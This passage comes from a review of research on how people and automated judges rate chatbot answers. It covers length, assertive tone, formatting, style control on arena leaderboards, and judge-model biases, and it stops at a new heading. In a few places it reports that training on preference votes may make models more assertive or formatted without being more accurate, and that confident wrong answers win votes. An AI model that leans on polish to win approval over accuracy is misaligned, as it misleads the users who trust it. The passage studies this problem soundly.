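Readers also differ in the styles they prefer. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, found that an authoritative tone slightly lowered an answer's chance of being preferred in one of three existing sets of votes. They then let ten people adjust the style of answers to suit themselves. The preferred style varied with personality, but the sample was too small to establish which personalities prefer which styles.

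In practical tasks, people can also prefer a tool that is less useful to them. In one experiment in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, people chose a car using either a conventional search engine or a search tool built on a language model. The language model sometimes gave wrong product information. People reported being more satisfied with it even when their decisions were less accurate.

### Believing longer explanations

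In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an AI answer was correct. Each person saw 40 questions. Some groups saw difficult multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with short answers from a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions so that the models would be sure of some answers and unsure of others, and as a result the models answered only 50 to 63 percent correctly.

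The researchers first showed people the explanations that the models wrote by default. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated how reliable the answers were. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, readers gave the correct one the higher probability 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which the readers couldn't see, were higher for the correct answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. These probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

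A second experiment varied the explanations but kept the answer to each question the same. The model justified the answer at length, justified it briefly or just stated it, and each version was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Long explanations typically ran to between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones to between 24 and 34. People became more confident as explanations got longer, though the extra length couldn't have made the answer more likely to be right. Longer explanations didn't help people judge the answers either. They picked out the correct answer 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, a difference too small to be evidence of a real effect.

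This is cleaner evidence about length than a comparison of existing long and short answers, where the longer ones may contain more information. However, the experimental conditions made readers unusually dependent on the text. They mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and those answering trivia questions were told not to look anything up. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the same answer as the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answer was right 39 percent of the time. Following a model they couldn't check was therefore no worse than trusting their own knowledge. But participants were thinking explicitly about whether each answer was correct, which many chatbot users don't do, so ordinary users may be even more trusting.

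In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers. A language model had written the rest, which physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. An earlier version of the paper also reports that participants were about as willing to act on advice from the inaccurate AI answers as on a doctor's advice.

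PsyPost, a psychology news site, points out that the doctors were volunteering on a forum, so they were probably trying to be useful, not to write the most thorough answer they could. This weakens the comparison with the AI answers, which may have done better because they were more thorough. The researchers also didn't vary the style of an answer while keeping its content fixed, so the study doesn't show how much of the trust came from fluency. It does show that people without medical training gave high marks to answers that physicians considered inaccurate.

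Specialists have noticed the same risk in diabetes advice. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Between Knowledge and Care*, had seven endocrinologists grade answers from four AI systems and interviewed them about their reasoning. The systems did well on factual explanations and lifestyle advice but worse on medication. The paper uses the term "fluency illusion" for polished language that makes clinical content seem more authoritative than it is. This is an interpretation of the interviews and grades, because the study did not compare the answers with less polished versions of the same advice.

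### Missing errors in confident text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models answer how-to questions, write product descriptions and summarise news articles. A hidden instruction told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use complex language or to use simple language. Paid crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A change of tone might change the real number of errors, so the three researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out answers in which the model declined to help:

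| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As answers became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors while the researchers found more. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers reported errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

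The percentages are rough because a sample of 300 across five styles gives about 60 answers per style. At that size, 24.6 percent is around 15 answers, and the difference between the assertive style and the one with no instruction is only two or three answers. The checkers were also testing their own hypothesis, which could have biased them. But neither problem can easily explain a gap as large as the one between 2 and 25 percent.

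The short time the crowdworkers spent checking may explain more. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read both answers and look for about seven kinds of error. The graduate students who fact-checked arena votes took longer. Many of the crowdworkers probably never looked up the claims that sounded right. If so, the assertive tone worked mainly by making a check seem unnecessary, as it did for the people who didn't buy information about confident advisers.

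A general impression of an answer can also affect specific judgments about it. To test whether the crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. They had told the crowdworkers that a statement's factual correctness doesn't depend on the question, but the crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in the mismatched answers. A bad impression may have made them see errors that weren't there, and a good impression could similarly make people overlook real errors.

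Answers that readers found more assertive also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but it is unclear which caused which, since a good answer may also come across as assertive. Hosking and colleagues then compared models at the same level of rated quality. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere had trained on preference scores by a different method. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality. The evidence is weak because the two models differed in many other ways, and experiments that vary the training itself are a better test.

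In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to evaluate GPT-5's reasoning on 15 items based on the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct. Eight of the answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers kept the reasoning but changed the conclusion in the last line to contradict it.

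Participants caught an estimated 25 percent of the errors in short answers, 54 percent in medium-length ones and 31 percent in long ones. Random guessing would have caught half, so people leaned towards agreeing with the AI on the short and long answers. When the answer was correct, they said so 71 to 81 percent of the time, with modest differences by length. Some participants spotted the contradiction, including one who wrote that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end".

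The evidence here for an ideal length is weak. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, running from 36 to 71 percent for medium answers, 13 to 42 for short ones and 17 to 49 for long ones. The researchers also didn't set the lengths in advance but sorted the finished answers into thirds, and all of them were fairly short, between 42 and 150 words. Each third had only two or three of the seven errors, so one unusually obvious contradiction could have raised the figure for medium answers by itself. There is stronger evidence that well-educated people who were looking for mistakes missed many of them, even though the text contained everything they needed.

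### When accuracy counts for most

A 2025 experiment points the other way. *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, by Kamoda, Asai and colleagues, used 300 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question had four answers, two by people and two by ChatGPT, one of them in a more casual style. Three crowdworkers rated every answer for factual accuracy, amount of information, formality and overall acceptability (from 0 to 3). The researchers then worked out how much each of the first three qualities contributed to acceptability.

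Going from completely inaccurate to completely accurate added about 2.05 points to an answer's score. Having the right amount of information, instead of too much or too little, added 0.74, and the right level of formality added only 0.34. The score had a correlation of 0.85 with the acceptability ratings of answers that the researchers had held back for testing. If readers generally judge this way, overall ratings mostly measure accuracy, and presentation has a minor influence. Raters preferred one of the ChatGPT answers 83 percent of the time, and they also rated the ChatGPT answers as more accurate, at about 2.5 out of 3 compared with 1.8 for the human answers.

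In an earlier part of their study, Hosking and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts, and a separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. A factual error lowered the score by only 0.35 points, compared with 0.76 for a formatting error and 0.95 for a refusal to answer.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain much of their disagreement. Kamoda and colleagues put their crowdworkers through several rounds of qualification, gave them ten relevant web pages for each question, and asked them to think about accuracy before giving an overall verdict. The raters spent about 13 or 14 minutes on each set of four answers. Hosking and colleagues told the people who gave overall scores to use whatever criteria they thought important, and gave them no list of errors to look for. When Hosking and colleagues also collected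 overall scores from the people who had checked for errors, those scores tracked the errors more closely, which is direct evidence that such differences matter. Readers apparently give accuracy a lot of weight when they have the means and a reason to check it.

Another possible explanation is that raters who liked an answer may have scored it highly on both accuracy and acceptability, as the crowdworkers did in reverse with the mismatched answers. In the study by Kamoda and colleagues, the same person gave both ratings, and no one checked the accuracy ratings independently. If so, the large weight shows that *perceived* accuracy predicts approval, and fluent but wrong answers could still win approval because they seem accurate. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to give raters the same support and compare their overall scores with an expert's record of the errors.

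### Giving readers something to check

If readers miss errors because they have no easy way to find them, a different display might help. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 81 people, who each read three short summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some summaries were true, and others were well-written inventions matched to the true ones in length and tone, such as an account of silk production under a fictional "Hua Dynasty". Each participant saw one summary on its own, one labelled as AI-made, and one with a panel showing how many of its claims had support and from which sources. They rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

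| Shown with the summary | Fabricated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Without a label or evidence panel, people rated the fabricated summaries slightly higher than the true ones, though the difference was well within chance. One participant explained that the texts "sound believable and well written". With the evidence panel, people rated the true summaries more than four points higher than the fabricated ones.

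The experiment has two important weaknesses. First, the groups did not see every combination of topic, truth and display. Where there was no label, the true summary was always about quantum computing and the fabricated ones were about silk or matcha. Quantum computing may sound less believable than those topics, which could partly explain why participants failed to tell truth from invention. Second, the panel was always right, because the researchers gave every true summary full marks and every fabricated one none. Participants only had to trust the panel, so the four-point gap is an upper limit on what such a display could achieve.

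A working version would need to calculate the marks automatically. Zhang and colleagues built one that splits a text into claims, searches the web for support and lowers the score if the model contradicts itself when asked the same question again. They tried it on 200 AI answers, of which another model had judged 41 to be false. When they compared a false answer with a sound one, the score was higher for the sound answer about 54 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. One reason was that popular misconceptions can have plenty of support online. The self-contradiction check alone did somewhat better, at 60 percent, but it cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

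Simpler changes have mixed results. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people rely less on wrong answers when the text cites sources or contains noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations without sources can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that AI makes mistakes have had weak and inconsistent effects.

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people's confidence in an AI system's answer fell sharply when its explanation began with "I am not sure". The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, with "I am sure" on its most probable answers and "I am not sure" on its least probable. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, however, perhaps because knowing that an answer is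 doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. A developer who adopted this wording might also lose votes, since the participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me* mostly passed over the answer that admitted ignorance.

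## Public votes: what the records of AI comparison sites show

Most experiments with AI answers have involved a few hundred people or fewer and used questions that researchers chose. Comparison sites have recorded more than a million votes by people who typed their own questions. But nobody controlled how the answers looked, so it is hard to tell whether a long answer full of headings won because of its style or because it was better. Analysts have mostly used style control to deal with this problem.

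### How style control works

Li and colleagues introduced style control to Chatbot Arena in August 2024, adapting a length correction that other researchers had built for an automated judge. They measured each answer's length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process, and counted its headers, list items and bold passages. Chatbots produce these three kinds of formatting with a simple code called Markdown.

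For each feature they first work out a relative difference between answers A and B, where *f* is the count:

$$d = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

If A has 520 tokens and B has 500, *d* is about 0.02. If A has 40 and B has 20, *d* is about 0.33, although the gap is again 20 tokens. They then rescale *d* so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all contests, which puts the four features on a common scale. With *z* for the rescaled difference, the rating formula becomes

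$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B + \gamma_1 z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 z_{\text{headers}} + \gamma_3 z_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_4 z_{\text{bold}})$$

Each coefficient *γ* shows how strongly a feature is associated with winning. A difference of one standard deviation in one feature, with the others equal, multiplies the odds of winning by *e* to the power *γ*. For example, a length coefficient of 0.249 multiplies the odds by 1.28, so the longer of two answers from equally rated models wins 56 percent of the time instead of 50.

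Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one 60 percent of the time, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. The plain formula gives it a lead of about 70 points. With a length coefficient of 0.249, style control attributes 43 of those points to length. That leaves a lead of 27 points, or a 54 percent chance of winning when the answers are equally long.

The length coefficient can't be estimated from votes between these two models, because one model's answers are always longer by the same amount. It comes mainly from variation in the length of each model's own answers. If models tend to do better than usual when their answers are unusually long, the coefficient is positive. The formula then also applies it to differences in the models' typical answer length. But a model may write more than usual about a question because it has more correct information to give. The coefficient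 then partly measures knowledge, so the wordy model loses more points than it should for length alone.

### From an option to the default

*Does style matter?* (2024), the original version of Li and colleagues' post, gives the first estimates. It appeared on the blog of LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. But long answers usually contain more formatting, so the features overlap. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold about tripled, to 0.056.

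The ranks changed as follows. Models whose ratings are too close to separate share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before style control, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With style control, it ranked seven places below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On harder questions, style control moved GPT-4o-mini from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to joint first. Formatting alone accounts for GPT-4o-mini's whole fall in the overall ranking, even though length had a much larger coefficient. A coefficient describes the average contest, but a model's change in rank also depends on how much its style differs from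 that of its rivals.

In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, under the name sentiment control. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sorted each chatbot's replies into five tones from very negative to very positive. When Arena controlled for emoji and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54 percent of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". These win rates are not adjusted for which models wrote the answers, so they may partly reflect that the strongest models of the time also tended to write in a positive tone.

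According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. Their own estimates from October 2026 show that the coefficients can shift between rounds of voting, since lists had the largest coefficient in one round and length in the next. Arena does not apply the correction everywhere. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the company returned to the formula without style control for chatbots that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

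In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to remove two other patterns it had noticed in votes cast during ordinary chats. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Few people would object to removing the advantage of appearing on the left, since position cannot make an answer better. It is harder to decide whether to remove the effects of length and formatting, because they can be part of what makes an answer good.

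### Scale AI's Showdown

Scale AI, which like Surge AI sells labelled data to AI developers, opened a competing leaderboard in September 2025. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the company collects votes by interrupting people during normal conversations in its chat application. They see two unnamed replies side by side, one from the model they were already using and one from a rival, and choose between them. Of the voters, 89 percent hold or are studying for a degree, and 60 percent voted three times or fewer.

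These voters also favoured long answers. The answer on the left won 20 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Showdown controls for differences in length, amount of Markdown and loading time. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first. OpenAI's o3, which often answered without Markdown, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone, but was ninth again with all three controls.

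Voters also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they associate a long wait with careful thought. But some slow answers came from models that reason before replying, which helped on difficult questions in Scale AI's own comparisons. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. Some of that drop may correct for voters who were impressed by the wait, and some may penalise the model for reasoning that improved its answers, but the formula attributes both effects to loading time.

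### 137,000 French votes

The most detailed analysis so far is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which uses votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate. It covers 137,293 French-language votes in which people picked a winner, and its main analysis of formatting covers 116 models. The researchers measured only the text visible when each person voted, because 11 percent of the conversations continued afterwards. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, and the other two are at a Paris university.

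They began with five kinds of formatting and then added length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer. All the estimates control for which model wrote each answer. The last column uses the 127,092 votes with every measurement available.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
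|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

An 11 percent rise in the odds increases an even chance of winning to only 52.6 percent, because the odds go from 1 to 1.11 and the probability is 1.11/2.11. In 1,000 contests that would otherwise be even, the answer with more bold text would win about 526, or about 543 with the 19 percent figure.

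Most estimates shrink from column to column because the features tend to appear together. When the researchers measure lists alone, the estimate also reflects the headers, bold text and extra length that usually come with lists. In the last column, the figure for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading any of these numbers as the effect of adding one feature to an answer.

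Variety of vocabulary had the largest positive coefficient in the full analysis, at 16.8 percent. The researchers measured it as the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words, which is almost unrelated to an answer's total length. Readers can see bold text at a glance but have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary. A varied vocabulary may reflect good style or precise terms for the subject, so it isn't clearly a matter of either presentation or content.

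Length by itself was associated with 8.3 percent higher odds of winning, but the association was much stronger among shorter answers. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6 percent higher odds in contests with shorter answers and 6.3 percent higher odds in those with longer answers. This pattern fits better with voters rejecting answers that are too short to cover the question than with a simple preference for length, which would presumably not weaken so much among long answers. It doesn't rule out some liking for length itself.

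The link with bold text was also much weaker in longer conversations. About 11 percent of the votes came after two or more questions from the user. When only formatting was analyzed, bold text was associated with 30.1 percent higher odds of winning after a single question and 7.4 percent after several. With length and language included, the figures were 15.8 and 3.1 percent. The figure for vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps people rely on visible structure when they know little else about the two models, and less once they have seen how each one handles a correction. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or aims. The number of turns also doesn't show how carefully anyone read.

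Correcting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, dropped 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The public leaderboard corrects for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, switching that correction on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Yet when the researchers corrected for formatting alone, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.985 with the old ones. Many models probably have such similar ratings that a small adjustment moves them many places.

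### Bias or signal?

GPT-5.3's jump to first place looks like a success for style control to anyone who already thought it was a strong model. Li and colleagues started similarly in 2024, by asking why Claude ranked so low when anecdotal experience suggested otherwise. A ranking that matches expectations is reassuring, but the expectations might be wrong. Style control also leaves some odd results in place, such as Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranking above its larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on Compar:IA.

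People who consider the advantage of well-presented answers a bias can cite experiments by Steyvers, Hosking and their colleagues, in which readers trusted longer explanations more and missed more errors in assertive answers. If arena voters react the same way, style control removes that bias.

The opposing view is that style control takes away credit a model deserves, because better models also organise their answers better and formatting can help readers. On Compar:IA, the models that used the most bold text, lists and headers also tended to have higher uncorrected ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Sascha Schneider and colleagues, covering 103 studies and 12,201 people, which found that cues such as headings and bold type improved learning from teaching materials. Both sides could be partly right, and the 0.60 correlation doesn't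 help to decide between them because the ratings come from the same votes that formatting may have influenced.

An independent measure of ability might help. If presentation is mostly a distortion, removing it should bring the ranking closer to the results of tests with answer keys. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven such benchmarks. These are the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

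| Benchmark | Models | Uncorrected | Formatting removed | Formatting, length and language removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

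Removing formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks. This is the opposite of what the bias view predicts, but the evidence is weak. The 95 percent confidence interval for each change includes zero, though only barely for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The seven results are also weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be, because the benchmarks share many of the same models and the first combines other benchmarks. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose positions changed so much on the public leaderboard, were missing from the comparison with the broadest benchmark.

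The benchmarks also don't cover everything that voters care about. They concentrate on science, mathematics, code and abstract puzzles, while Compar:IA's users also ask about cooking, politics and careers. When the researchers compared their rankings with LMArena's, which also come from votes, removing formatting slightly raised all four correlations, but the intervals for these changes again included zero.

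More votes of the same kind would not show whether bold text sways voters or tends to appear in better answers. If the answer with more bold text won 526 of 1,000 contests between evenly matched models, the two answers might have been equally good on average, and the bold text might have swayed a few voters. Or voters might have ignored it, and the models might have used more bold text when they had a clear set of steps to offer, which made those answers better slightly more than half the time. The site would record the same 526 wins in both cases. In the second case, the clear set of steps is a confounder, a factor that affects both the presentation and the vote. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and also more likely to be right.

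The same difficulty affects any attempt to find the answer in the voting data. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models that used more formatting lost more rating points under style control, with a correlation of −0.98. This confirms that the correction removes credit for formatting, but it would do so whether or not the credit was deserved. They also found that bold text was more strongly linked to winning among low-rated models (20.3 percent) than among high-rated ones (13.5 percent). Weak models may gain more from looking good, but their formatting may also vary more with how well they interpreted the question.

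A site could separate the two cases by randomly showing some voters an answer with its formatting and others the same answer without it. Any difference in the votes would then come from the formatting. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they intended to run randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them two years later. Zilinskas and colleagues predict that if readers use formatting mainly as a cue when they know little else, removing it should change more votes after one question than after several.

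Even after such a trial, the right ranking would depend on its use. If the trial showed that bold text wins votes because it helps readers find the step they need more quickly, a company choosing a chatbot for its customers would want a ranking that counts this. A hospital that wants to know which model makes fewer errors would want a ranking that doesn't, and would also need someone to check the answers. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation.

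### Checking the answers that people voted for

Surge AI re-read 500 votes from LMArena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52 percent of them. The cake-pan contest was one of its examples. In another, the winning answer wrongly said that a line from *The Wizard of Oz* comes when Dorothy first sees the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly placed the line at her arrival in Oz. Surge AI concludes that the site rewards confidence, length and formatting over facts.

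If every vote were a choice between two answers, people voting at random would disagree with Surge AI about half the time, so a disagreement rate of 52 percent would mean that the votes carried no information about quality as Surge AI judged it. This is hard to reconcile with the fact-checking study by Chiang and colleagues, in which visitors usually agreed with the experts. But Surge AI may have read pairs of answers that were closer in quality, on which careful readers also disagree. The figure could also depend on how Surge AI treated ties, how it picked the 500 votes and whether its readers knew which answer had won. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells evaluation services that compete with Arena's.

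Some of Surge AI's other criticisms seem overstated. It describes visitors as skimming for two seconds before they vote, but in the smaller arena that Huang and colleagues ran, partly at a research conference, 77 percent of votes passed checks that included whether the voter had time to read both answers. Surge AI also says that LMArena has no quality control, but since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. That should catch people who click at random, but not careful readers who believe a false claim.

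Arena does not seem to have answered Surge AI directly, but its *FAQ* says that good evaluation should reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". *Search Arena* (2025), a study of more than 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, gives a more specific reason to trust the original voter. Only the person who typed a question knows what they wanted from it, and anyone who reviews the vote later has to guess. The study therefore treats the winning answer as the one that suited that person better, without assuming that it was correct. This is a good defence of votes on travel plans or difficult emails. It does little to defend the vote on the cake pans, because the pans were different sizes regardless of what the voter wanted.

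How much this matters depends on how often people ask about facts. In a sample of 50 from the study *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), only 12 responses contained factual claims. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. But 9 of the 12 had at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. By contrast, one user who was an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it invented something. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that errors are common in the minority of answers that can be checked for accuracy, and that catching them depends heavily on what the voter already knows.

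### Harsher voters, steady rankings

Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a change in Chatbot Arena's records from May 2023 to August 2024. They used 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same during that time, either because the developer had published a dated, fixed version or because the model's files were public. If people judged the same pair differently a year later, changes to the models were unlikely to be the reason.

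Votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1 percent overall, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and across those pairs together it went from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. To check whether people had started asking harder questions, Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject and difficulty. The rise was almost as large after the adjustment, and it was still 1.30 points a month on easy questions in English.

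Judgments from the same internet address also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month, so the change didn't come only from new kinds of visitor. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against an average one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6 percent of the time) as at the beginning (19.4 percent).

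Relative judgments were much steadier. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the higher-rated model about two-thirds of the time, with no upward or downward trend. The ratings come from the same votes, so this shows that voters' preferences were consistent. A steady preference for long or well-formatted answers would produce the same pattern.

The votes also don't show why people became harsher. They may have come to expect more as AI improved, or read more closely and noticed more flaws. The records end in August 2024, so the trend may have changed since. If it has continued, a company that tracks thumbs-up ratings for one unchanged model could see them fall even though the model's answers are no worse. Chen and colleagues tested a correction that subtracts the drift measured on other unchanged models over the same months. For the 18 models with the most data, this cut the average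 rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

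## Tests of automated judges

The randomised trials that researchers have called for on arenas are much easier to run with an automated judge, because a researcher can show it two answers, change the formatting of one, and have it compare them again.

### Why developers use them, and how researchers test them

The main attraction of automated judges is their low cost. At the rate Hosking and colleagues paid their crowdworkers, 1,000 comparisons would cost £600. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared the fees and speed of a range of automated judges. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 for 1,000 judgments and typically took two seconds for each. JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict with probabilities but no explanation, cost 4 cents for 1,000 judgments and typically took 0.15 seconds for each.

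In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who were then running Chatbot Arena, reported that GPT-4 as a judge agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time. But agreement cannot reveal a bias that people and automated judges share. If both favour long answers, that shared preference will make them agree more often.

Researchers test automated judges on pairs of answers for which they already know the right verdict. They may pad or reformat one answer without changing its content, so that a fair judge should call a tie. Or they may plant an error in one answer, so that the judge should pick the other. Putting the error in the longer or better-formatted answer tests whether presentation can outweigh accuracy. Most researchers also show each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first.

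Automated judges did poorly in the first such tests. Zheng and colleagues padded the lists in some answers with reworded copies of the same items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude usually preferred the padded answer, though GPT-4 rarely did. In *Style over Substance* (2023), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Benjamin Feuer and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies.

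### The same content in a different form

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. In one set of pairs, the two answers had the same content, but one used Markdown formatting and the other was plain prose. In another set of 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer one.

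| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Automated judges don't all have the same biases. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred Markdown but slightly preferred shorter answers. It still favoured longer answers when the extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40 percent of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88 percent of pairs.

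A preference for Markdown could be reasonable if Markdown is easier to read. To check, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57 percent of the time on average, GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Soumik concludes that the four judges are biased, though two people are too few to establish how much readers in general like Markdown. Asking a judge to reason step by step before deciding reduced the preference but did not remove it, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

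These scores are easy to overinterpret. When two answers have the same content, a judge that doesn't call a tie must choose based on little except presentation, so even a slight preference can decide nearly every verdict. The same judge might ignore formatting when one of the answers is wrong.

### A plain right answer against a polished wrong one

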